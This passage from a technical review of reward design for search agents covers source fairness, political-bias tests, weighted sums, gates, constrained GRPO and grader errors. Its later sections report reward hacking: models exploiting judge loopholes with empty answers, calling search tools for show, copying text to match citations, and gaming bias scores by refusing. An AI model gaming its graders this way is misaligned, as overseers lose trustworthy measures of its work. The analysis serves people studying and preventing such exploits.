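where a is +1 or −1 depending on the document's group, |Q| is the number of questions and μ sets the price. Suppose a document with a = +1 has relevance 0.80 and one with a = −1 has relevance 0.78. If the price comes to 0.005, the totals are 0.795 and 0.785, and the first document stays. If it comes to 0.02, they are 0.78 and 0.80, and the second replaces it. Near-ties therefore change first. The program tries 81 values of μ and keeps the best set that meets the limit. Charging each attempt for its part in an exposure gap works in the same way, except that it changes the agent and not its reading.

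The table gives the measured bias with three documents per question.

| Model | Political, before | Political, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.76 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.47 | −0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.36 | 0.04 | −0.62 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.47 | 0.05 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

The measured bias ended within the limit in 17 of the 24 combinations of model, topic and number of documents. The selections in the table scored between 0.81 and 1.00 for relevance, where 0 represents the least relevant documents available and 1 the most relevant.

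Retrieval itself can strongly affect gender bias. Llama's gender bias was −0.07 without documents but −0.80 with a single document, because the collection contained far more biographies of men and the retriever favoured them further. A reward for the agent could not correct the imbalance in the collection.

A model can score well on this measure by refusing to answer. When given no documents, Mistral refused every gender question and scored a perfect 0. Zhao and colleagues warn that the score means little unless one also checks how often the model answers. A reward based on this score would therefore need a separate term that rewards answering.

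Balancing the answers can also require supplying more documents from one side. Without documents, Qwen chose the left-leaning answer 90% of the time, so the formula has to supply more right-leaning documents than left-leaning ones. The output then looks neutral, but left-leaning sources get less exposure because of the model's bias. The method also requires that every document have a group label and that neither answer to a question be better, and few real searches meet these conditions.

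### Equal exposure or exposure by merit

Fairness between sources is simple when the sources are equally good. Suppose instead that sources A and B each offer 100 items, 80 of A's and 40 of B's suit the user, and the agent will select 120 items.

| | From A | From B | Suitable items selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure by merit | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Equal exposure | 60 | 60 | 100 |

Selecting every suitable item gives A twice as much exposure as B, in proportion to the number of suitable items on each site. To equalise exposure, the agent has to leave out 20 suitable items from A and include 20 unsuitable ones from B. A suitable item would then have a 75% chance of selection on A and a 100% chance on B. Each rule is unfair by the other's standard unless the two sites have the same number of suitable items, and training cannot remove this conflict.

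Equal exposure can even harm the source it is meant to help. Cimpean and colleagues describe this risk in hiring, where a company might hire underqualified women to meet a quota and later cite their performance as a reason to prefer men. Similarly, users who received B's 20 unsuitable items might conclude that B is a bad shop.

Merit is hard to measure because an agent learns little about sources it never selects, just as an employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. If B improves after the agent has stopped choosing it, its merit score stays low. Totals for whole sites can also hide unfairness within a site, for instance if one large seller receives all of A's exposure. In simulations of hiring and fraud detection, Cimpean and colleagues found that fairness between groups and fairness between individuals did not necessarily occur together.

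An engineer cannot settle this by tuning a weight. Cousins and colleagues argue that designers of algorithms should optimise a notion of fairness that others have agreed on, ideally society, government and the groups affected. Because people find it hard to specify a trade-off in advance, Cimpean and colleagues suggest a practical method that trains several policies with different balances between performance and fairness. Stakeholders then choose one after seeing how much of each the policies achieve. For a shopping agent, the stakeholders would include buyers, who mostly gain from merit, and small sellers, who may prefer a guaranteed share. In practice, the company that runs the agent will decide unless someone makes it consult the stakeholders, and it may have a commercial interest in the result.

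### Balance between political viewpoints

People disagree most about fairness when the sources differ in politics, because they also disagree about merit.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one attempt to train for political even-handedness. Since early 2024, the company has used reinforcement learning to reward its Claude models for responses that fit a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and another is to avoid strong partisan stances where reasonable people can disagree. These traits can be judged from a single response, so the reward doesn't have to be computed over a batch of responses.

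Anthropic tests the result with pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing political sides. A grader checks whether the two responses have similar depth, engagement and evidence. This resembles swap consistency but swaps the viewpoint instead of the name, and Anthropic presents it as an evaluation, not as the reward. Over 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. These tests cover single replies to short prompts and do not measure which sources an agent would choose over a long search.

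Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the pairs of responses, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of a sample. In a similar test, human graders agreed with each other on 85% of pairs. Yet Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response seemed helpful but did not do what the prompt asked. If a developer used such a grader's scores as a reward, a model might learn to write polite evasions.

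Another way of measuring gives very different results. *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性*, from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), summarises a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive topics. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning arguments. GPT-5.5 leaned left on almost every topic. A model can help both sides equally well when asked and still lean one way when nobody specifies a side. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition.

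The US government nevertheless requires the language models it buys to be neutral. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in July 2025, and OMB, the White House budget office, turned it into contract requirements in its memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Models must be "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies may request the results of bias tests, such as those using prompt pairs, but the memorandum sets no passing score. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

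Agencies have applied the order differently. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from its final contract clause but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Pentagon issued contract templates on October 20, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* adds that contractors must answer a notice about a possibly non-compliant output within 15 business days. A complaint about one output, like a single choice of website, is a poor test of a tendency that shows only across many cases.

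Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Smith (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that the government's position is itself ideological, because it assumes that well-designed AI produces neutral truth and treats efforts to reduce discrimination as political interference. An industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI called the draft purchasing rules vague and hard to implement, since language models give probabilistic answers. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports testing for bias but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much less open to political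 abuse than the drafts, though an official could still use it to pressure a supplier.

The designer of a search agent would again face the conflict between equality and merit. If nine of ten sound studies on a question reach the same conclusion, an answer that cites one study from each side gives the two views equal exposure but misreports the evidence. An answer that cites the two sides nine to one reports the evidence correctly, but will look partisan to anyone who distrusts the field. A reward based on a simple count of viewpoints would favour the first answer, even though the second is more accurate. So before training starts, someone has to decide which questions have answers that the evidence supports and which are open disputes about values, where balance makes sense.

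The federal wording adds a complication because an agent's preference for certain news outlets, like the one Khan and colleagues measured, probably arises unintentionally, whereas a reward that corrects it is an intentional judgement about the right balance. The principle allows judgements that users can readily see, so publishing the rule behind the reward may be a developer's safest course.

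## Combining several objectives in one training signal

A search agent can receive separate scores for correctness, safety, faithfulness and fairness, but the training update needs a single advantage for each token. So the designer has to decide how far a good score on one objective can make up for a bad score on another. The designer can take a weighted sum of the scores, grant one score only when another is good, separate minimum requirements from goals to improve, or cap the agent's average rate of misbehavior.

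### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score r_k by a weight w_k and adds the results:

R = w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + … + w_n·r_n

VERITAS combines its scores in this way. If every weight is positive and training finds the policy with the highest average reward, no other available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. This guarantee is weak, because an agent that often gives dangerous answers can still satisfy it if making the agent safer would reduce its accuracy.

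The weights also determine how much safety the agent will give up for correctness. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and an unsafe query subtracts 0.5. The agent then gains from an unsafe query whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPAgentBench-2K* that medical agents can likewise accept the penalties for unsafe decisions if the reward for accuracy is large enough. A penalty above 1 would remove this incentive in the example, but it could also teach a cautious agent to stop searching.

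### How GRPO changes the weights

Under GRPO, a reward term's weight alone does not determine how much the term matters. For example, suppose the faithfulness weight is 0.05, as in VERITAS, and there are two groups of four trajectories.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages | Gain from being faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four correct, two of them faithful | 1.05, 1.05, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 2.0 |
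| Two correct and two wrong, one of each faithful | 1.05, 1, 0.05, 0 | +1.05, +0.95, −0.95, −1.05 | 0.1 |

The same term is worth 20 times as much in the group where every answer is correct. In general, being faithful is worth w/σ, where w is the term's weight and σ is the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. If the trajectories differ only in faithfulness, the weight cancels, just as the penalty for wrong answers did in groups with no correct answer.

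The influence of a small reward term therefore changes during training. It is large on questions the agent always gets wrong, small on those it sometimes gets right, and large again once it always succeeds. On very hard questions, the faithfulness term alone would determine the update before the agent had learned to find anything. This gives designers who use GRPO another reason to introduce such terms gradually, as VERITAS does under PPO.

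Leaving out the division by the standard deviation makes the gain 0.05 in both groups. Yang, Zeng and Li used this fix for abstention, but it can make a model worse at one of its objectives. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, 76.3% of the model's test outputs had the correct format, but without the division, none did. This may be because ordinary GRPO magnifies format differences whenever the correctness scores are tied, and this model needed the magnified differences to learn the format.

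Liu and colleagues instead normalise each score separately and then add the results:

A_i = Σ w_k · (r_k,i − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

where the mean and standard deviation of score k run over the group. In the first group of the table, correctness contributes nothing because it is the same for all four, and faithfulness contributes +0.05 or −0.05. In the second group, faithfulness again contributes +0.05 or −0.05. Being faithful is therefore worth 0.1 in both groups. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which leaves the groups comparable.

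This method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies the method to a search agent.

Normalising each reward separately makes the weights more meaningful, but the rewards are still added together. In an example from *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on caregiver agents, one run scores 8 for reaching its goal but commits a safety violation, while another scores 5 and stays safe. Even under GDPO, the unsafe run could get the higher advantage.

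### Gates

Changing the weights may have little effect when one objective is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. In their experiments, models first learned to write briefly, which is easier than solving the problems, and accuracy fell early in training. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points.

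The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Adjusting the weight had a more predictable effect because the model could no longer earn the easy length reward without solving the problem.

A rule of this kind is a gate. With correctness C and faithfulness F, it has the form

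R = C + w · C · F

If C is 0 or 1 and F and w are not negative, a wrong answer always gets a reward of 0 and every correct answer gets a higher one. CaRR applies this kind of gate to citations.

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, use a gate to encourage long searches without rewarding pointless ones. Their agent searches with an engine that is sensitive to wording, so it may have to try several names for the same thing before it finds the right page. A judge grades the answer y as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The accuracy reward is 0.9y, and the agent gets a bonus for its N tool calls:

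bonus = min(0.005·N, 0.15) · 0.9y

A fully correct answer earns 0.945 after 10 calls and 0.99 after 20, and the bonus for additional calls stops growing at 30. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of the number of calls. Malformed or repetitive output also incurs deductions.

The gate, which gives the bonus only for correct answers, matters most when every attempt fails. All the attempts then earn 0, so extra calls bring no advantage. If the bonus didn't depend on the answer, GRPO would turn a few extra calls into a large advantage, and the agent would learn to keep searching without finding anything.

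However, it does not discourage an agent from padding a successful run. If two correct attempts make 10 calls and two make 20, the longer ones get an advantage of +1 even if the extra calls found nothing useful. The reward in *SAAS* instead penalises surplus searches in correct runs. The better choice presumably depends on whether an agent tends to give up too early or search too long.

The trained 9-billion-parameter agent was more accurate than its starting model on three search benchmarks, improving from 51.1% to 59.8% on XBench, from 32.0% to 35.9% on WebWalkerQA and from 36.4% to 38.5% on BrowseComp-ZH. Nong and colleagues attribute these gains to a larger context and a method for discarding old search results, so they are only weak evidence that the gate helps.

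### Why correctness should not gate safety

Rewarding citations only when the answer is correct makes sense because a well-cited wrong answer may be more convincing than a badly cited one. It is also of little use, so the designer loses little by giving it 0. The same condition suits safety less well, because a dangerous query does harm even if the final answer is wrong. The table compares four rewards, where C is 1 for a correct answer and H is 1 for an unsafe run.

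| Reward | Correct, safe | Correct, unsafe | Wrong, safe | Wrong, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: C − 0.5H | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Safety counts only if correct: C(1 − 0.5H) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness counts only if safe: C(1 − H) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C if safe, −1 if unsafe | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If safety is rewarded only when the answer is correct, safe and unsafe wrong answers get the same score. When all four attempts at a hard question fail, training does nothing to discourage the unsafe ones. Rewarding correctness only when the run is safe removes the reward for unsafe correct answers, but wrong answers still tie. To separate them, the designer has to score an unsafe run below a safe failure, as in the last row. Many harmful requests also have no reference answer, so their reward cannot depend on correctness, and SafeSearch scores them separately.

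Giving a negative score for every violation also has a drawback. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues measured this drawback in agents that had to finish tasks within a stated number of steps, tool calls or tokens (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, 2026). They trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters in a set of simulated apps and a simple grid world. One reward gave 1 for success within the budget and 0 otherwise. Another was the same except that it gave −1 to every run that exceeded the budget.

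The agents trained with the −1 penalty generally stayed within budget most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks. Their rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the plain gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the strong penalty made the agents hesitate near the limit. The plain gate may be the better choice for token budgets, because overspending on tokens is a minor fault, but a designer might accept the −1 penalty's lower success rate to deter dangerous searches.

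### Minimum requirements and goals to improve

Real products have too many objectives for a single gate. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SearchLLM, which answers searches on the Chinese social media platform RedNote. The model plans what the user needs to know, chooses evidence from posts and web pages that other software has retrieved, and writes an answer, so it does less of the searching than a full search agent.

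Its reward has two layers. The bottom layer contains minimum requirements:

- **Factual grounding:** the answer makes no unsupported claims and declines when there is no evidence.
- **Basic quality:** the answer is readable and doesn't contradict itself or earlier turns.
- **Format:** the answer has the right structure and an acceptable length.

The upper layer contains qualities to improve, such as understanding the request, choosing useful evidence, covering several aspects of a topic and putting the main answer first. Simple rules check format and length, and LLM judges grade most of the rest.

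The program combines the m minimum scores s_i, each between 0 and 1, into a factor B, and the upper-layer scores into a weighted average U. The reward is their product:

B = exp( (1/m) · Σ log( (s_i + δ)/(1 + δ) ) )

R = B · U

B is a geometric mean. The constant δ, set to 0.01, keeps the logarithm finite when a score is 0. If the answer meets every requirement, B is 1 and the reward equals U. If it fails some of them, B is lower and reduces the credit for everything else. A weighted sum would add the two layers, so an answer could make up for invented facts by being rich and well organised.

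Each minimum requirement a designer adds weakens the others. With three requirements, a complete failure on one reduces B to about 0.21. If all nine criteria that Wu and colleagues list in the bottom layer enter the formula, one complete failure reduces B only to about 0.60. An answer that fails one requirement but scores 0.9 on the upper layer then receives a reward of 0.54, more than an answer that passes every requirement and scores 0.5 on the upper layer. Using the lowest score instead of the mean would avoid this, but it would ignore improvements on all the other requirements.

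Wu and colleagues say the bottom layer guarantees reliability and safety, but none of the nine criteria directly checks for harmful content. A designer who wanted to prevent dangerous answers would have to add a criterion that does.

The table gives average scores from the reward system itself, for the starting model and for two versions trained with GRPO on the same set of scores.

| Training | Factual grounding | Basic quality | Format | Use of evidence | Usability |
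|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.918 | 0.968 | 0.970 | 0.581 | 0.794 |
| Weighted sum | 0.971 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.586 | 0.860 |
| Layered reward | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.709 | 0.910 |

The layered reward did better than the weighted sum on every measure here except basic quality. Its largest advantage was in the use of evidence, which belongs to the upper layer. Wu and colleagues criticise the weighted sum for sometimes sacrificing the minimum requirements during training, but the model trained with it finished with higher scores on all three requirements than the starting model. The layered reward also did best when human experts compared answers to 1,000 queries without knowing which model wrote them.

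In a live test on RedNote, each version of the system received 10% of the traffic. With the trained model, the share of sessions in which users stayed on the answer for more than five seconds was 1.03% higher than with the starting model, and the rate at which they immediately searched again was 2.81% lower. Human reviewers found few severe errors in daily checks. The test shows that the trained model worked in a real product, but it doesn't show that layering works better than a weighted sum, because the comparison was with the starting model. People may also spend more than five seconds on a wrong answer.

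Grading took far more computing power than training the model. Of the 18 machines Wu and colleagues used, 16 ran the reward system.

### Constraints with an adjustable penalty

With a penalty like SafeSearch's −1.5, the designer has to guess which number will make the agent safe enough. Constrained training lets the designer state the desired result instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[H] ≤ d

If H is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, E[H] is the harmful rate. The budget d is the highest rate the designer will accept. A program then trains the agent on R − λ·H, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty that the program adjusts as training proceeds. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) give a common rule for adjusting it. With h as the measured harmful rate and α as the step size, it is

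λ ← max(0, λ + α·(h − d))

If the harmful rate is 0.12, the budget is 0.02 and the step size is 0.5, the update adds 0.5 × (0.12 − 0.02) = 0.05 to λ. If λ was 0.40, it becomes 0.45, and a harmful response then lowers the agent's reward by 0.45. The penalty keeps rising while the agent exceeds its budget. If the harmful rate later falls to 0.01, each update lowers λ by 0.005, which gives correctness more influence again.

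In theory, with unlimited data, this procedure finds the best policy that meets the limit, but in real training it isn't guaranteed to. The multiplier changes only after the program has measured a violation, and the model may not learn to comply however high the penalty gets. Still, a harmful rate of 2% is easier to explain to users or regulators than a penalty of −1.5.

### Normalising reward and cost separately

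Using a multiplier with ordinary GRPO brings back the scaling problem. If all four attempts at a question are correct and two are unsafe, the size of the penalty cancels out when GRPO normalizes the rewards, so raising it has no effect.

In other groups, raising λ also reduces the gain from a correct answer. Suppose two attempts are correct and two are wrong, with one unsafe attempt of each kind. As λ rises from 0.05 to 1, that gain falls from about 2.0 to 1.4, even though the weight on correctness stays the same. This happens because the larger penalty increases the standard deviation that divides both terms.

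Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse this effect and solve it by normalising reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier:

A_i = λ_R · A_i(reward) − λ · A_i(cost)

Girgis and colleagues set λ_R to 1 − λ, or to 1 minus the sum of the multipliers if there are several constraints. In the group of four correct attempts, the gap between safe and unsafe runs is now 2λ, so raising the penalty widens it as intended. They acknowledge that the update still doesn't exactly match the original constrained problem. In a group of 16, for example, a single unsafe run loses about 3.9λ, but if eight runs are unsafe, each loses only λ.

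The researchers tested the method in a grid world, on grade-school mathematics and on driving. The driving experiment is useful because it compares weighted sums, a gate and constraints on the same task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path from images and text. They set constraints for the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and keep to the correct direction in 99% of scenes. The overall score combines safety with progress and comfort.

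| Training | Avoids at-fault collisions | Stays in drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 |
| Weighted sum, best of four versions | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.623 |
| Gate: any serious violation earns 0 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.612 |
| Constraints, normalised together | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 |
| Constraints, normalised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 |

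The weighted sums and the gate all made the car progress further along its route, but their overall scores ended below the starting model's. Girgis and colleagues attribute the gate's poor result to its weak signal, since the reward is 0 after a single violation, however well the car did otherwise. Constraints worked better, especially with separate normalisation, but the car still left the drivable area in 7.2% of scenes, above the 1% budget. On a harder set of artificial scenes, PPO with constraints scored 0.536, slightly higher than Constrained GRPO's 0.516.

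*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to robot arms that must complete tasks without hitting obstacles. A video model predicts the outcome of each series of movements, so the robot can practise without damaging anything. Two smaller models estimate progress and the chance of a collision, and the program normalises these scores separately. The multiplier rises while the average collision cost is above 0.2.

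In simulation, SafeDojo completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best competing method. When obstacles were in positions the robot had not met in training, SafeDojo was only competitive with the best method that doesn't use a video model. These results support the approach for robots, but the video model also contributes to them, and a harmful search query is harder to recognise than a collision.

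### Constrained training of agents that use tools

Nobody appears to have published a search agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier to keep its rate of harmful behavior below a fixed limit. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent to stay within different search budgets, but it does not limit harm, and it uses GRPO on one combined reward.

The medical agent benchmark of Chen, Liu and colleagues uses 2,428 cases from real visits to general practitioners. An agent questions a simulated patient, requests examinations and tests, and then either treats the patient or refers the case to a specialist. The safety costs count both missed and unnecessary referrals. Chen and colleagues found that Constrained GRPO did better than training without constraints, but safety failures were still far too common for clinical use.

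Their tests of existing models show why both kinds of error need a limit. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of the necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% of them, but it failed to treat 71.8% of the patients a general practitioner could have managed. An agent could meet a limit on missed referrals by referring everyone. Likewise, a limit on harmful answers would need a second limit on needless refusals, or a reward for useful answers.

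Lamb and colleagues tested multipliers on tool-using agents. They limited how often an agent could exceed each step, call or token budget, and gave each budget its own multiplier. With one multiplier for all budgets, an agent could exceed the tight ones and make up for it by staying within the generous ones. The same concern applies to rates of harmful answers. An agent that gives harmful answers 20% of the time in one of ten equally common categories, and never in the other nine, has an overall rate of 2%.

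A multiplier alone did poorly in these tests. Its rate of success within budget averaged 7.5 percentage points below the best method at each budget, while the simple gate averaged 3.3 points below. Adding a penalty that grew with the amount over budget reduced the multiplier's gap to 2.9 points, the smallest of any method. That is only slightly better than the gate, and most comparisons used a single training run, so there is little evidence so far that constraints work better than a well-chosen gate for tool-using agents.

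Constraints may suit fairness better, because exposure is already an average over many runs. A designer could require that neither of two equally good sites receive more than 55% of the selections, and let a multiplier set the penalty for choosing the favoured site. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) develops a theory for such limits on a model's whole distribution of answers, with safety and fairness among the uses. The experiments test only whether training models to answer more consistently improves them.

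### Why a low average can hide severe failures

An agent that stays within its limit on harmful answers can still do serious harm. A 2% limit allows 20,000 harmful answers per million dangerous requests, and it counts a mildly unsafe answer the same as one that helps someone kill many people. Giving severe answers more weight only partly solves this. If an ordinary harmful answer counts as 1 and a catastrophic one as 100, one catastrophic answer in 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the average, half of a 0.02 limit.

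The designer could set a separate budget of zero for the worst category. Its multiplier would then rise after every violation and never fall. But training can discourage only behaviour that appears in the sampled attempts, and a very rare failure may never appear. Even after 300 attempts without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Attackers who search for the failure may trigger it much more often than the training prompts do.

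Lamb and colleagues conclude that enforcing a strict budget still requires an external cutoff. Their cutoff is reliable because a program can count steps or tokens exactly. For safety, a search agent would need a filter that recognises dangerous queries, but the one Zhan and colleagues tried prevented only a small share of the harmful answers.

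## Errors in the graders and how agents exploit them

Weights, gates and constraints all act on a grader's scores, and an agent trained on those scores learns from the grader's mistakes as well as its correct judgements.

### What each kind of grader can check

The table compares the main options. An entailment model is a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another.

| Grader | What it can check | Cost | Typical errors |
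|---|---|---|---|
| String rule | Whether certain words appear | Almost none | Rejects rephrasings and accepts the right words in the wrong context |
| Entailment model | Whether one short text follows from another | Low | Rejects very short answers and links that are only implied |
| Distilled reward model | One kind of judgement, learned from a larger model's labels | Thousands of labels at the start, then low | Copies the larger model's errors and weakens when the agent's style changes |
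| LLM judge | Almost anything a prompt can describe | One model call or more per trajectory | Favours certain styles and misses some kinds of fault |
| Rubric, usually with an LLM judge | Several qualities separately | Writing the items, plus the judge | Gives credit for half-met items and ignores qualities nobody listed |

While developing VERITAS, Zhou and colleagues compared a string rule with an entailment model for testing whether an agent's last piece of reasoning supported its answer. On Search-R1's answers to Natural Questions, the string rule passed 80.8% and the entailment model 58.3%. They read a number of cases and found that the entailment model often rejected short answers that plainly followed from the reasoning, so they kept the string rule.

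When checking Search-R1's queries, the entailment model agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94.7% of them, so it looked like a good, cheap substitute. But on HotpotQA queries from another agent, DeSA-3B, the two agreed only 48.8% of the time, close to the 46% expected by chance. Claude passed 36.1% of those queries, while the entailment model passed 63.6%. A grader that works on one agent's writing can fail on another's, so it could also become unreliable during training as the agent's writing changes.

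Training needs so many grades that designers often use a cheaper grader than they would like. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose training grader cost one-fifth as much as the model used to evaluate the agent. For SafeSearch, Zhan and colleagues labelled 192 answers to harmful prompts and compared three judges' verdicts with those labels. Llama-Guard-4-12B, a specialised safety classifier, was right about safety 78.1% of the time, GPT-OSS-20B 89.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 94.3%. They trained with GPT-OSS-20B as a compromise between reliability and efficiency.

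### Why average accuracy is not enough

An accuracy of 89.1% says little about what an agent will learn. In SafeSearch's reward, before scaling, an unsafe answer scores −1.5 if the judge catches it. If the judge misses it and also considers it fully helpful, it scores 4. When the judge misses a share m of such answers, their average score is

4m − 1.5(1 − m) = 5.5m − 1.5

This beats a bare refusal, which scores 1, when m is above 45%. It beats a safe answer that scores 2.7, about the trained 7B agent's average on RRB, when m is above 76%. The thresholds are higher if the judge rates the missed answers as less helpful, reaching 56% and 93% at a helpfulness of 3.

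A judge that misses 11% of unsafe answers overall is far below all these thresholds. But it could still miss 90% of one particular kind that makes up 1% of the unsafe answers the agent writes before training. That kind would add less than one percentage point to the overall miss rate, and a sample of 192 answers would probably contain only one or two examples. Yet each such answer gets an average reward of 3.45, more than most safe answers get, so whenever the agent writes one, the update is likely to make similar answers more probable. As the agent writes more of them, the judge's accuracy falls even though the judge hasn't changed.

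### Which errors an agent finds first

Training can reward a loophole only after the agent has stumbled on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how common a faulty behaviour has to be before it spreads. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. Beforehand, they listed 14 kinds of empty answer that judges sometimes accept, such as stray symbols and stock phrases, and estimated how many rewards each kind would earn per training step:

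expected rewards = N · p · f

The expected number of responses of a given kind that the judge accepts per step is N × p × f, where N is the number of responses per step (256 here), p is the share of responses of that kind, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. If the model writes one kind 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of those, the judge accepts about 3.1 per step. If the model writes a kind only 0.3% of the time, the judge accepts about 0.7 per step, even if it accepts 90% of them.

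The model learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of exploit with the most expected rewards came first in all 12, while the kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

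In the main runs, no exploit spread within 300 steps if its expected rewards started below 1.92 per step. The original model wrote these empty answers far too rarely to reach that level, so Lyu and colleagues had planted them in its fine-tuning data. A very rare flaw may therefore go unexploited throughout a short run, but its rarity isn't lasting protection. In three of four additional runs, an exploit that had started at only 0.89 to 1.46 replaced the first one because the judge accepted it more often.

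In one experiment, exploits spread only on hard problems. With GRPO and a group of eight responses, an exploit that earns the group's only reward has an advantage of about 2.5, whereas each rewarded response has an advantage of about 0.5 when six are rewarded. Developers of search agents favour hard questions because easy ones provide little signal, so they may face the same risk. However, the experiment covered only mathematics and one small model.

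### Agents that search for show

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploit specific to search agents, called tool-call hacking. A typical reward for deep research agents combines correct format with a correct answer. An agent can earn both by calling a search tool in the proper form and then answering without using the results. The paper gives two signs of this behavior. The agent relies more and more on a few tools, whatever the question requires, and meaningful changes to the search results don't change its reasoning or its answer. Ma and colleagues observed the first sign in DeepResearcher, an agent trained on the live web, whose choice of tools narrowed steadily during training.

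Their remedy makes the agent state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the passages it used. A program then alters the cited passages and measures whether the agent's verdict changes. If the probability the agent gives to "helpful" drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when the program damages the passage, the reward for that step is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. An agent that would call any passage helpful gets no reward, because its verdict doesn't change. This tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence, but the agent could still answer from memory. With the full method, the mix of tools stabilized instead of narrowing.

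Agents can exploit citation rewards in ways other than padding. *DR Tulu* gives the example of an agent that copies retrieved text word for word so that its citations match perfectly. It also reports that a higher training reward didn't necessarily mean a better score on its benchmarks.

### Rubric scores that rise while answers get worse

The most detailed evidence comes from models that answer medical and science questions without searching. Their rewards come from rubrics much like those for research reports.

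In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two different judges. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical rubric items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the items the model had just started to get credit for were rejected by the whole panel. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

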